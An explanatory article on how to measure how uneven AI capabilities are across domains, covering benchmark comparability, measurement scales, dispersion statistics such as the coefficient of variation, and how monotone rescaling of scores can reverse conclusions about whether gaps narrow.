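# How to measure the spread of AI capabilities across domains

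## What does it mean for AI progress to be uneven across domains?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some kinds of work better than others, and they improve faster at some than at others. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), pairs two results that show how uneven their performance is. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. Finding out whether AI is becoming more or less uneven requires measurement, but Olympiad points and percentages of clocks have no common unit.

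"Uneven" can refer to levels of capability or to rates of improvement. If a weak domain improves faster than a strong one, progress is uneven, but the levels may grow more alike. Any gap in levels stays the same if every domain improves at the same rate. The disagreement over whether AI is growing more lopsided is about levels, and specifically whether the domains are further apart at a later date than at an earlier one.

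### Where "jagged" came from, and why people want to measure it

Hans Moravec described this unevenness in 1988, before it was called "jagged", when he noted that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. The term goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues on how AI affects the work of professionals. It circulated as a Harvard working paper in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026 (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). The frontier is a boundary between tasks where AI assistance improved people's work and tasks where it made the work worse, and it did not follow how hard a task looked to a person.

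People have since used the word for other things. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists uses of it for larger models that do worse than smaller ones on some tests, for accuracy that declines when a model reasons longer, and for performance that collapses as problems get more complex. None of these is unevenness across domains. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, stays closer to the original sense and defines it explicitly by comparison with people. A model is jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one, so a model with the same pattern as people counts as smooth. The paper also proposes a jaggedness index based on that comparison.

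Morris and colleagues give several reasons to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. Users who see a model excel at one task may trust it too much on the next. Uneven systems may complement workers, who keep an advantage where the model is weak, while more even systems may replace them entirely once they are cheap enough. They argue that unevenness can both create and limit safety risks. A model with superhuman coding skill and little common sense could cause accidents, but its weaknesses also keep it dependent on human help. Because planning a biological attack takes several skills at once, a rise in a model's weakest abilities may be more worrying than a further gain in its strongest. These are hypotheses, and Morris and colleagues call for research to test them.

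Weak spots also matter for judging how close AI is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides cognition into ten domains and scores the models then available near 0% on long-term memory storage, which it calls perhaps the most significant bottleneck. A good average across the other nine domains doesn't make up for this in a job that requires remembering what happened the week before.

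### Benchmarks, domains and frontier scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests computer use with 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, on a real Linux desktop. The model gets an instruction and a view of the screen, and it sends mouse and keyboard actions. When it stops, a script checks whether the machine is in the right state. The best model in 2024 completed 12.24% of the tasks, and human testers completed 72.36%.

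A domain is a group of related tasks, such as mathematics, software engineering or visual perception. Benchmarks test only particular tasks, so treating a benchmark score as a score for the whole domain is an inference, and sometimes a poor one. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version of the OSWorld computer-use test but 20.6% on its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), so whether AI seemed good at using a computer depended on the test. The median task takes a person about two minutes on the old test and about 1.6 hours on the new one. The 20.6% counts only tasks that the model finished completely; with credit for partial work, it scored 54.8%. The 20.6% is also out of date, since according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, that newer model beats all others on OSWorld 2.0 at any given cost.

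The frontier score on a benchmark is the best score any model had reached by a given date. It can move very differently from the scores of one company's models. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems in graded tiers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026 and its later Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Anthropic's score rose by nearly 80 points, but the frontier score rose by 13 at most, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already scored about 75%.

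Normalisation converts raw benchmark scores into numbers meant to be comparable across domains. Stanford HAI expresses each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline on the same test. The best OSWorld score in its 2026 report, 66.3%, becomes about 92% of the human baseline of 72.36%. On the clock test, 50.1% becomes about 56% of the human baseline of 90.1%. Normalisation alone widens the gap between the two scores from 16 points to 36.

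### Why 60% on one test is not 60% on another

If a model scores 60% on a mathematics test and 60% on a computer-use test, the matching scores are almost no evidence that it is equally good at mathematics and computer use.

Benchmark tasks differ in more ways than their labels suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the 361 OSWorld tasks in common use and found that about 15% need only a terminal, where the user types text commands. In another 30% or so, a model can replace much of the clicking with short programs. A "computer-use" score therefore partly measures programming. The tasks also change over time. The benchmark's maintainers rewrote most of the instructions in July 2025 and had altered about a tenth of them again by the time of the review, so a score of 60% from before the July revision is not quite the same result as 60% from after it.

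Benchmarks also differ in their floor, the score a model can get with no ability at all. Blind guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and almost nothing on a test that requires a written proof. In OSWorld, about 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and the correct response is to declare them infeasible, so a program that gave this answer every time would score about 8%.

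The highest achievable score also differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld tasks contain serious errors, such as a wrong answer key, so a flawless model might score at most about 90%, or somewhat more if some of those errors are lax checkers that pass bad work. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions between 2% and 42% for nine well-known benchmarks. However, its chart labels these figures as precision among 50 items, which suggests they are shares of the questions that a statistical filter had flagged as suspicious, so the rates for whole tests are probably lower.

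Equal scores on two tests can represent different levels of performance because of the tests' floors and ceilings alone. For example, if a four-option mathematics test has 2% faulty questions, its useful scores run from 25% to 98%, and a score of 60% lies 48% of the way up that range. On OSWorld, where useful scores run from about 8% to 90%, the same score lies 63% of the way up.

Difficulty is harder to correct for. The questions on one test may all be about equally hard, so a small gain in ability lets a model answer most of them, while another test may range from trivial to nearly impossible, so scores rise slowly. Epoch AI has fitted curves relating benchmark scores to a general index of capability, and finds that some are steep and others shallow. A ten-point gain on a steep benchmark represents a smaller improvement in capability than the same gain on a shallow one.

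Benchmark scores are written as percentages but have no common unit, which makes them incommensurable in a looser sense than Euclid's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, Euclid called two magnitudes incommensurable when no third magnitude goes into both a whole number of times.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual vocabulary for describing what one can do with such numbers comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information.

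An ordinal scale tells us only which of two results is greater. The standard example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. Squaring every number on it would give an equally good scale, because only the order matters. A change like this, which keeps the order but may change the distances between values, is called a monotone rescaling.

An interval scale also fixes the size of differences. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. But the zero is a convention, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so four metres is twice as long as two metres, and the ratio is the same in inches.

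The distinction matters here because spread is measured by the distances between scores. Stevens allowed medians and percentiles on an ordinal scale, but means and standard deviations only on interval scales and above. He didn't insist on this in practice and granted that researchers who broke the rule often got fruitful results, but he warned that their figures are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Statisticians have disputed his typology ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* is one example. The warning about unequal steps holds even without the typology.

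Benchmark scores that count solved tasks have a true zero, and 40 tasks is twice 20. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that hardly anyone cares about the count itself. People care about the ability behind it, and the score is a roughly ordinal measure of that ability. If one pupil gets six answers out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that he is 50% better. Equal increases in score also aren't equally valuable. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent, whereas a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative at almost any success rate.

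Measuring how far apart two domains are requires a single scale that covers both. Separate interval scales for mathematical ability and computer use would not be enough, because each would have its own arbitrary zero and unit, as temperature scales and calendars do. Asking which domain is ahead would make no more sense than asking whether 20 °C is ahead of the year 2020.

### Spread at the frontier, spread within a model, correlation across models

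People who argue about unevenness often mean different quantities, and two hypothetical models can show the difference. Model A scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in computer use, while model B scores 60 in mathematics and 80 in computer use. The example assumes for now that points are comparable across the two domains.

Suppose one model scores 80 in one domain and 60 in another, and a second model has the reverse scores. The best score in each domain is 80, so the spread between domains at the frontier is zero, but the spread within each model's profile is 20 points. The correlation between the domains across models, which measures whether models that do better in one domain also do better in the other, is −1. Now suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 30 and 50 in computer use, respectively. The correlation is 1, yet computer use trails mathematics by 30 points in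 every model's profile and at the frontier.

The frontier spread describes what AI as a whole can do at a given date, for someone free to pick the best model for each job. The best scores may come from one model or from several. R&D World (2026) compiled scores for five models from Anthropic and OpenAI on seven benchmarks. Claude Mythos 5 has most of the best scores, but an earlier preview version leads on computer use, by 85.4% to 85.0%, and on one form of a very hard general exam. The frontier in this table is nearly identical to Mythos 5's own profile, and a user would not notice the difference between using Mythos 5 for everything and picking the best model for each job.

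Some models have more uneven profiles across domains than others. On the six benchmarks in that table for which GPT-5.5 has a score, its best and worst results are 43 points apart, while those of Mythos 5, working as a single agent, are 29 points apart. These are raw points from different tests, so the comparison is reliable only to the extent that the points are comparable. Morris and colleagues call a model jagged when its profile is uneven, and this profile is what matters to someone who uses one assistant for everything.

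Correlation is the easiest of the three to misread. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and of 0.68 for pairs from different categories such as mathematics and coding. Models that rank high on one test therefore tend to rank high on others, but this doesn't show that AI is even across domains, because rank correlations don't measure the distance between them. Part of the correlation also comes from comparing models of different ages, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test. Among the differences that remain, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a weaker pattern in which some models are good at acting as agents but poor at vision and mathematics.

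In real data, abilities can be highly correlated across AI systems and still vary widely within each system. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several AI systems along eight dimensions. The better systems are better at most things, but the profiles have broadly the same shape, with language and factual memory among the strongest abilities in nearly every system and action planning among the weakest.

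### Two domains, two dates

An example with four invented scores contains most of the difficulty. Each domain has one benchmark, and the figures are frontier scores.

| Domain | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% | 95% |
| Computer use | 20% | 60% |

The second row resembles the record of OSWorld, where the best score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, according to Stanford HAI. Both benchmarks show improvement, and mathematics has the higher score at both dates. Computer use ends at 60, where mathematics began. This may mean that computer use has caught up with the mathematics of the earlier date, or it may mean nothing, since the two 60s come from different tests. Any further conclusion, such as whether the two domains drew closer together, depends on which score differences count as equal, and a monotone rescaling of the four scores can reverse it.

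## Which statistic should summarise the spread?

Different statistics can lead to different conclusions about the spread, even when applied to the same scores. To isolate the effect of this choice, we can assume for now that a percentage point is worth the same in every domain.

### Five measures of dispersion

Let x₁ to xₙ be the scores of n domains at one date, and x̄ their mean. The range is the highest score minus the lowest. The standard deviation, s, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the median absolute deviation is the median distance from the median score, m. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly use for incomes, is the average difference between two scores divided by twice the mean. The table applies all five to the invented scores for mathematics and computer use.

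| Statistic | Formula | Earlier date (60, 20) | Later date (95, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | largest x − smallest x | 40 | 35 |
| Standard deviation | s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n) | 20 | 17.5 |
| Median absolute deviation | median of abs(xᵢ − m) | 20 | 17.5 |
| Coefficient of variation | s / x̄ | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Gini coefficient | ΣᵢΣⱼ abs(xᵢ − xⱼ) / (2n²x̄) | 0.25 | 0.11 |

All five statistics fall. The table contains less information than five independent measures would, because with only two domains the range is always twice the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient is always half the coefficient of variation.

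The differences between these statistics are clearer with longer lists. For example, five domains scoring 90, 85, 80, 75 and 10 have a range of 80 points and a standard deviation of 29.4, but a median absolute deviation of only 5. If the weakest score rises to 70, the range drops to 20 and the standard deviation to 7.1, while the median absolute deviation stays at 5 because it doesn't depend on how far the outlying score is from the rest. This is useful if the 10 came from a broken test, but a serious fault if the 10 is real, since people who call AI uneven often have in mind a single very weak ability, such as the near-zero long-term memory reported in *A Definition of AGI*. The range also has a weakness, because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores, and adding domains can raise it but never lower it.

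### Why the coefficient of variation needs a true zero

Open Measure's *Ratio Scale (Dictionary Entry)* records that Stevens listed the coefficient of variation under ratio scales, which have a true zero. On a scale without one, the coefficient depends on where zero is placed. For example, two days at 10 °C and 20 °C have a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of 15, so the coefficient is 5 divided by 15, or 0.33. In Fahrenheit, the same days are at 50 and 68 degrees, and the coefficient is 9 divided by 59, or 0.15. The Gini coefficient has the same problem because it also divides by the mean.

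Benchmark scores have a true zero, but a score of zero does not mean zero ability, since a model that solves nothing on a very hard mathematics test may still be fairly good at mathematics. On a scale meant to measure ability itself, someone has to choose the zero point. If they set it at the average person's ability, the mean across domains may be close to zero or negative, and the coefficient of variation, which divides by the mean, is then enormous or meaningless.

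The range, the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation don't depend on where the scale's zero is. They depend on the unit, but their proportional change between two dates doesn't, so the standard deviation in the example falls by an eighth in any unit. This assumes that every domain's scale changes in the same way. Moving the zero of one test alone, for instance to subtract the score expected from guessing, changes the distances between domains and so can change any statistic in the table.

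### Scores and error rates can show opposite trends

Results can also be reported as error rates, the share of tasks a model fails. In the example, the error rates are 40% for mathematics and 80% for computer use at the earlier date, and 5% and 40% at the later one. Subtracting every score from 100 does not change the distances between them, so the standard deviation is still 20 points at the earlier date and 17.5 at the later one. But the coefficient of variation of the error rates rises from 0.33 to 0.78, while that of the scores falls from 0.50 to 0.23.

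This happens because the mean changes much more than the spread. The average score rises from 40 to 77.5, so the coefficient for scores divides a slightly smaller spread by a much larger mean. The average error rate falls from 60 to 22.5, so the coefficient for errors divides that same spread by a much smaller mean.

Both trends are correct as statements about ratios. The ratio of the mathematics score to the computer-use score fell from 3 to about 1.6, while the ratio of the computer-use error rate to the mathematics error rate rose from 2 to 8. Someone who wants to know how much work AI can finish in each domain may care about the ratio of scores, and someone who has to find and repair the failures will care about the ratio of error rates.

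Neither ratio is good evidence that the domains drew together or apart. If computer use had ended at 55% instead of 60%, both domains would have gained 35 points and the gap between them would have stayed at 40. The coefficient of variation would still have fallen to 0.27 for scores and risen to 0.80 for errors. Because frontier scores never go down, the coefficient has a built-in tendency to fall over time for scores and to rise for error rates.

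### Correcting for the ceiling

Health economists faced this problem before AI researchers did, because they also work with percentages that can be reported in two ways, such as the share of children who are vaccinated or the share who are not. *When the technical is also normative* gives an example using the concentration index, a relative of the Gini coefficient that measures how strongly health is associated with social position. For the same population, the index is 0.095 when calculated from health and −0.152 when calculated from ill-health. The sign should flip, since better-off people have more health and less illness, but the size changes too.

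*Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?* (Erreygers, 2009) derives two indices that work for both attainments and shortfalls, one of the Gini type and one of the coefficient-of-variation type. *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2025) proves that an index ranks distributions consistently for attainments and shortfalls only if it gives each distribution the same value in both cases. The standard deviation does this, but the ordinary coefficient of variation and Gini coefficient do not.

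A drawback of the standard deviation is that a high mean score limits it, because scores can't go above 100%. If the mean is μ, the standard deviation can be at most √(μ(100 − μ)), which is 49 points at a mean of 40 but only 30 points at a mean of 90. When models have nearly mastered a whole set of tests, the standard deviation has to be small, however much the underlying abilities differ.

Permanyer and colleagues therefore measure inequality as a proportion of the maximum possible at the given mean. In the running example, the standard deviation is 41% of its maximum at the earlier date and 42% at the later one, so by this measure it no longer falls. With only two domains, the true maximum is lower, because two scores with a mean of 77.5 can be no further apart than 100 and 55. The standard deviation rises from 50% to 78% of that lower maximum.

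Their data on hepatitis B vaccination show how much this can matter. Between 1990 and 2012, average coverage across countries rose from near zero to 90%. Over that period, the coefficient of variation fell throughout, the standard deviation rose until coverage was about halfway and then fell, and the normalised standard deviation stayed level at first and fell later. Benchmark scores also often rise from near 0% to near 100%, so their standard deviation may rise and then fall only because the scale is bounded at both ends.

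The case for this normalisation is partly ethical. Once everyone is at the top or the bottom of the scale, no further transfer from the worse-off to the better-off is possible, and Permanyer and colleagues hold that all such situations are equally bad. AI domains have no welfare, so that argument doesn't apply to them, but the mathematical limit on the spread does. The standard deviation is still the best default of the five for comparing two dates, provided that it is reported with the mean and the weakest domain's score, and that most scores are well away from 0% and 100%.

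### The coefficient of variation in published AI research

Two papers from January 2026 use a coefficient of variation to describe how uneven AI is, but one applies it to scores and the other to error rates.

*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 304 models on Chinese-language tasks and scores each model from 0 to 1 on 22 dimensions. It defines a model's "capability inconsistency" as the standard deviation of these scores divided by the sum of their mean and 0.1. The added 0.1 keeps the index from becoming very large when a weak model's mean is close to zero. Fang, Li and colleagues chose the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) partly because it doesn't depend on a model's overall level, but adding 0.1 makes the index depend on that level. A model with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 gets an inconsistency of 0.40, while a model with half those scores gets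 0.33.

Before calculating the index, Fang and colleagues adjust the scores for the difficulty of each dimension, which they estimate from the average performance of ten top models. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it removes much of the unevenness that the models share. If all ten do badly at planning, planning counts as difficult, and a model that does equally badly shows no particular weakness there. A model with the same profile as the average of the ten should come out as almost perfectly even. The index is therefore unsuitable for judging whether the frontier as a whole is uneven.

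Fang and colleagues mainly report correlations and rankings, and give no values of the index for individual models. The average correlation between two dimensions across models is only 0.26. They also ranked the models under three sets of weights, favouring general language ability, professional knowledge or reasoning. Each model's largest shift in rank averaged 11.4 places, compared with about 5 on older Chinese benchmarks. This supports their warning about single leaderboards, although 11 places in a list of 304 is not a large shift. Rank shifts also don't measure how far apart the domain scores are.

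*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) proposes the coefficient of variation of domain error rates. Gans explains the idea with a bridge that has spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing it spends 80% of the walk on the long span, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. In his model of AI, the pylons are tasks a system can already do, and the spans are gaps where it has to interpolate, with larger errors in longer gaps. A benchmark that tests each gap once therefore makes the system look more reliable than it is for users, who land in the long gaps more often.

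The size of this effect depends on the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gap lengths. The average gap that users meet is (1 + CV²) times the plain average. For the bridge, CV is 3 divided by 5, or 0.6, so the factor is 1.36 and the average rises from 5 metres to 6.8. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres but leaves the factor at 1.36. In this model, a system can improve everywhere and stay just as uneven in relative terms.

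This is harder to apply to real benchmarks because nobody can observe the gaps directly. Gans substitutes the error rates of domains and presents the result as a diagnostic, which is informative when the domains with more errors also make up more of what users ask for. Where usage data exist, he prefers to weight each domain's score by how often users encounter it. He also points out that two sets of gaps can have the same coefficient of variation even if only one contains a few catastrophic gaps, so his reporting template allows the tenth-percentile score or the worst few domains as alternatives.

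In the running example, the coefficient of variation falls from 0.40 to 0.20 under the ReLE formula with no adjustment for difficulty, but rises from 0.33 to 0.78 under Gans's formula. A reader who knew only that both papers use a coefficient of variation could easily mistake these results for contradictory findings about AI.

Another option is to build a penalty for unevenness into the average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores in *A Definition of AGI* with alternatives such as the geometric and harmonic means, which a single weak domain pulls down sharply. In the running example, the harmonic mean is 30 at the earlier date, ten points below the arithmetic mean, and 73.5 at the later date, four points below. This is a sensible way to score generality, but the harmonic mean can rise because performance improved overall or because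 it became more even, so a rise doesn't show whether the gaps between domains changed.

### Which domains are on the list, and how much each one counts

If one domain scores 90 and another 50, the standard deviation is 20. Splitting the strong domain into three, such as algebra, geometry and number theory, each scoring 90, lowers the standard deviation to 17.3, although no model has changed. The range stays at 40, the median absolute deviation falls from 20 to 0, and the coefficient of variation of error rates rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Splitting the weak domain into three as well brings the standard deviation back to 20.

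Entering a domain three times gives it three times the weight. For two domains that are g points apart and have weights w and 1 − w, the standard deviation is g√(w(1 − w)), which is largest when the weights are equal.

Lists of benchmarks contain many such weights that nobody chose deliberately. Fields where tests are easier to write and mark tend to get more of them. A planned list has the same problem. Four of ReLE's seven core domains are education, health care, finance and law, while reasoning and mathematics share one. Scores in the professional domains correlate with each other at 0.54 to 0.61, but at only 0.26 with general domains such as reasoning and language. The professional domains therefore partly overlap, and weighting all seven domains equally would count that overlap several times.

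Weighting by use, as Gans recommends, is better for describing what users experience. It can mislead as a guide to capability because, in Gans's model, users who can tell where a system is unreliable stop using it there. Usage records then contain few tasks from the weakest domains, so the system can look more even than it is. Equal weights on a fixed list of domains are cruder but avoid this problem. A comparison over time needs the same list and weights at both dates. Recalculating the spread with each domain left out in turn will show whether the result depends on a single domain.

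## Can rescaling the scores reverse the verdict?

The comparisons so far have assumed that a percentage point is worth the same anywhere on the scale. Without that assumption, rescaling the scores can change whether the gap between the two invented domains grew or shrank, even if it keeps the scores in the same order. Mathematics rose from 60% to 95% and computer use from 20% to 60%, so the gap shrank from 40 points to 35. If each point above 60% counts double, perhaps because the hardest tasks are solved last, the gap grows from 40 to 70. If each point below 60% counts double instead, the gap shrinks from 80 to 35.

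### The condition for a gap to narrow

Let M₁ and M₂ be the leader's scores at the two dates, and C₁ and C₂ the laggard's. Let f be any monotone rescaling, so that f(p) rises whenever the score p does. The gap is f(M₁) − f(C₁) at the earlier date and f(M₂) − f(C₂) at the later one. It narrows if the later gap is the smaller, and rearranging the terms gives the condition:

f(M₂) − f(M₁) < f(C₂) − f(C₁)

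The gap narrows exactly when the leader gains less than the laggard on the scale f. The leader makes its gain higher up the scale, so whether the gap narrows depends on how much a step there is worth compared with a step lower down.

If both domains improve and the leader stays ahead, some f will always make the gap narrow and another will make it widen. The earlier gap runs from C₁ to M₁ and the later one from C₂ to M₂. Because both ends have moved up, the earlier gap includes scores below the later one, and the later gap includes scores above the earlier one. An f that is steep over those lower scores and nearly flat elsewhere makes the earlier gap large and the later one tiny, so the gap narrows. An f that is steep only over the higher scores makes it widen. In the running example the two gaps don't overlap, since the earlier one runs from 20 to 60 and the later one from 60 to 95.

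The same argument holds for any number of domains. If the highest and lowest scores both rise, one choice of f can squeeze all the later scores together while keeping some of the earlier ones apart, and another can do the reverse. The range and standard deviation can therefore rise or fall, depending on f.

Frontier scores never fall, so the order of the scores alone determines whether the gap between two domains narrows or widens only when one domain's score stays the same. If the leader's score stays the same and the laggard's rises, the later gap lies inside the earlier one and is smaller under every f. If the laggard's score stays the same and the leader's rises, the gap widens under every f. However, a leading domain's score often stays the same only because it has reached the test's ceiling, in which case the narrowing may not reflect the underlying abilities.

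Rescaling also can't undo a change of lead. If computer use overtook mathematics on a common scale, it would do so under every f, although the choice of f would still determine whether the new lead was larger than the old one. Psychologists apply the same rule to experiments. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that a monotone transformation can generally remove a difference between two effects if the lines on the graph don't cross, but lines that cross will still cross afterward. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example with percentages much like benchmark scores. If the share of words people recall is only an ordinal measure of how strong their memories are, it isn't meaningful to say that memory faded faster in one group than in another.

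A finding that the gap between domains has not changed is even more sensitive to rescaling. Economists often assume that two groups would have changed by equal amounts if a policy had not affected one of them. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, prove that this assumption holds under every monotone rescaling only if the whole distribution of outcomes shifts equally in both groups. For two domains with a single score each, the gap is constant on every such scale only if their scores are equal at both dates or neither score changes.

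### Log-odds, retries and chains of tasks

Doubling the points above 60% is artificial, but scales that people have good reasons to use also give different verdicts. The table applies seven such scales to the running example, with p as a fraction between 0 and 1. Each row has its own unit, so the gaps are comparable only within a row.

| Scale | f(p) | Earlier gap | Later gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
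| Square root | √p | 0.33 | 0.20 | narrows |
| Raw score | p | 0.40 | 0.35 | narrows |
| Square | p² | 0.32 | 0.54 | widens |
| Log-odds | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1.79 | 2.54 | widens |
| Normal quantile (probit) | the z-value below which a share p of a normal curve lies | 1.09 | 1.39 | widens |
| Retries | ln(−ln(1 − p)) | 1.41 | 1.18 | narrows |
| Chains | −ln(−ln p) | 1.15 | 2.30 | widens |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of successes per failure. At the earlier date, mathematics had 1.5 successes per failure and computer use had 0.25, a ratio of 6. At the later date they had 19 and 1.5, a ratio of 12.7. The gap in log-odds is the logarithm of this ratio, so it widens. This result depends heavily on the last few points of the mathematics score. If mathematics had ended at 90% instead of 95%, the ratio would have stayed at 6 and the gap would not have changed. A few errors in the answer key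 could make that five-point difference.

The square root and the square belong to the family f(p) = pᵏ, with k equal to 0.5 and 2. Raising k makes points near the top worth more relative to points near the bottom. The gap narrows at k = 1 and widens at k = 2, and the change happens at about k = 1.2. That value curves the scale only gently, making a point gained at 90% worth about a quarter more than a point gained at 30%. Anyone who concludes from the raw scores that the gap between these two domains narrowed is assuming that the true scale has less curvature than this.

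Squaring the scores also has a practical meaning. If a model completes each task with probability p, and its successes are independent, it completes two tasks in a row with probability p². For jobs made of two benchmark tasks, mathematics rises from 36% to 90% and computer use from 4% to 36%, so the gap between them grows from 32 points to 54. Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on whether the unit of work is one task or two, which benchmark designers choose when they decide how long a task should be.

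The last two rows of the table depend on a similar choice. If users can retry a failed task and recognise a success, the computer-use model would have needed about 4.1 attempts per task to match the mathematics model's success rate at the earlier date, and about 3.3 at the later date. By this measure, computer use has caught up somewhat. If users instead need several tasks done in a row without a mistake, the earlier mathematics model could complete about 3.2 tasks in a row as often as the computer-use model completed one. The later mathematics model could complete about 10, so by this measure the gap has widened considerably.

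Both calculations treat attempts as independent and all tasks as equally hard. Real models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so retries help less than calculated and long chains of similar tasks succeed more often. Still, people retry failed tasks and need long jobs finished without errors, so both measures are relevant in practice, even though they give opposite answers.

All this assumes that the same f applies to both domains. If each domain has its own rescaling, the two gains can be any size, independently of each other, and mathematics need not even be ahead. Correcting for guessing and faulty questions is a mild example, since it stretches each test by a different amount. With the useful ranges assumed earlier (25% to 98% for mathematics, 8% to 90% for computer use), mathematics rises from 48% to 96% of its range and computer use from 15% to 63%. These two linear corrections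 remove most of the narrowing, as the gap now goes from 33.3 points to 32.5.

### How school testing met the problem

Researchers who study children's test scores have argued about this for decades. Many use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The resulting ability scale looks more like a real unit than a count of right answers does, but Lord (1975) showed in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory* that researchers still have much freedom in choosing the scale. In six data sets, harder questions also appeared to separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply. Lord found this pattern inconvenient and removed it by transforming the scale.

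Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, argue that no test data can show which ability scale is correct. If we replace ability with any increasing function of it, and adjust the curve that links ability to right answers to match, the new model predicts the same answers with the same probabilities. The usual choice of a logistic curve is therefore an assumption about the scale.

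Bond and Lang asked whether this affects a well-known finding. Earlier research had reported that the gap in reading scores between black and white children in the United States is modest at the start of kindergarten and widens sharply in the first years of school. If so, something in those years must be causing the gap to grow.

They begin with a test of three skills that children learn in a fixed order. Of two black pupils, one has mastered no skills and the other has mastered two. Of two white pupils, one has mastered one skill and the other has mastered two. A year later, each child has mastered one more skill. If the score is the number of skills mastered, the gap between the group averages is unchanged. If the second skill is worth almost nothing, the gap falls from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If only the second skill is worth anything, the gap grows from zero to 1.15.

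Bond and Lang tested how far real data allow this, using the reading scores of 11,414 children in a national survey. They searched among flexible order-preserving curves for the ones that made the gap grow the most and the least, then repeated the search on a second survey with about 2,800 children in each grade. The table gives the gap in standard deviations at the start of kindergarten (in the second survey, at some point during the kindergarten year) and in third grade, about four years of schooling later.

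| Scale | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.40 → 0.75 | 0.25 → 0.61 |
| Least growth | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.24 → 0.06 |
| Most growth | 0.11 → 0.75 | 0.05 → 0.63 |
| Best prediction of later scores | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.24 → 0.19 |

In the second survey, the same children's answers can produce a gap that shrinks almost to nothing or one that grows from almost nothing, depending on the scale. Some of the extreme scales look odd, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps, but Bond and Lang don't rule them out for that. A reading test may really contain a few important steps, such as recognising letters and then words, and the distribution of wealth is at least as odd.

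For the last row, they tried to choose a scale on principle, using the one on which an early test best predicts a later one. The gap still grows in the first survey, but only after first grade, and it shrinks slightly in the second. This criterion narrows the range of results but doesn't settle whether the gap grows or shrinks, and a scale that makes scores predictable doesn't necessarily have equal steps.

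Part of the reason for such wide bounds also applies to AI. In the first survey, about 95% of children scored lower on entering kindergarten than the lowest-scoring child did in third grade. The early and late gaps were therefore on different parts of the scale, and a rescaling could stretch one while hardly changing the other. When frontier AI scores rise quickly, their early and late gaps also fall on different parts of the scale. AI researchers also have less data to constrain the choice of scale, because a frontier has only one score per benchmark and date, whereas Bond and Lang had thousands of scores for each grade.

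### Ruling out the unreasonable scales

One reply is that nobody believes in the extreme scales, so an analyst should restrict f to curves that someone could defend and report the range of results. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested this approach on surveys that ask people to rate such things as their life satisfaction. They scored each rescaling from 0 for a straight line to 1 for the most extreme curve. They also ran an experiment to estimate how unevenly people space the steps of such scales, and found only mild departures from even spacing. They then recalculated the results of 72 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimated effects could change sign if any monotone rescaling was allowed, but only about 20% could within the limits that the experiment made plausible.

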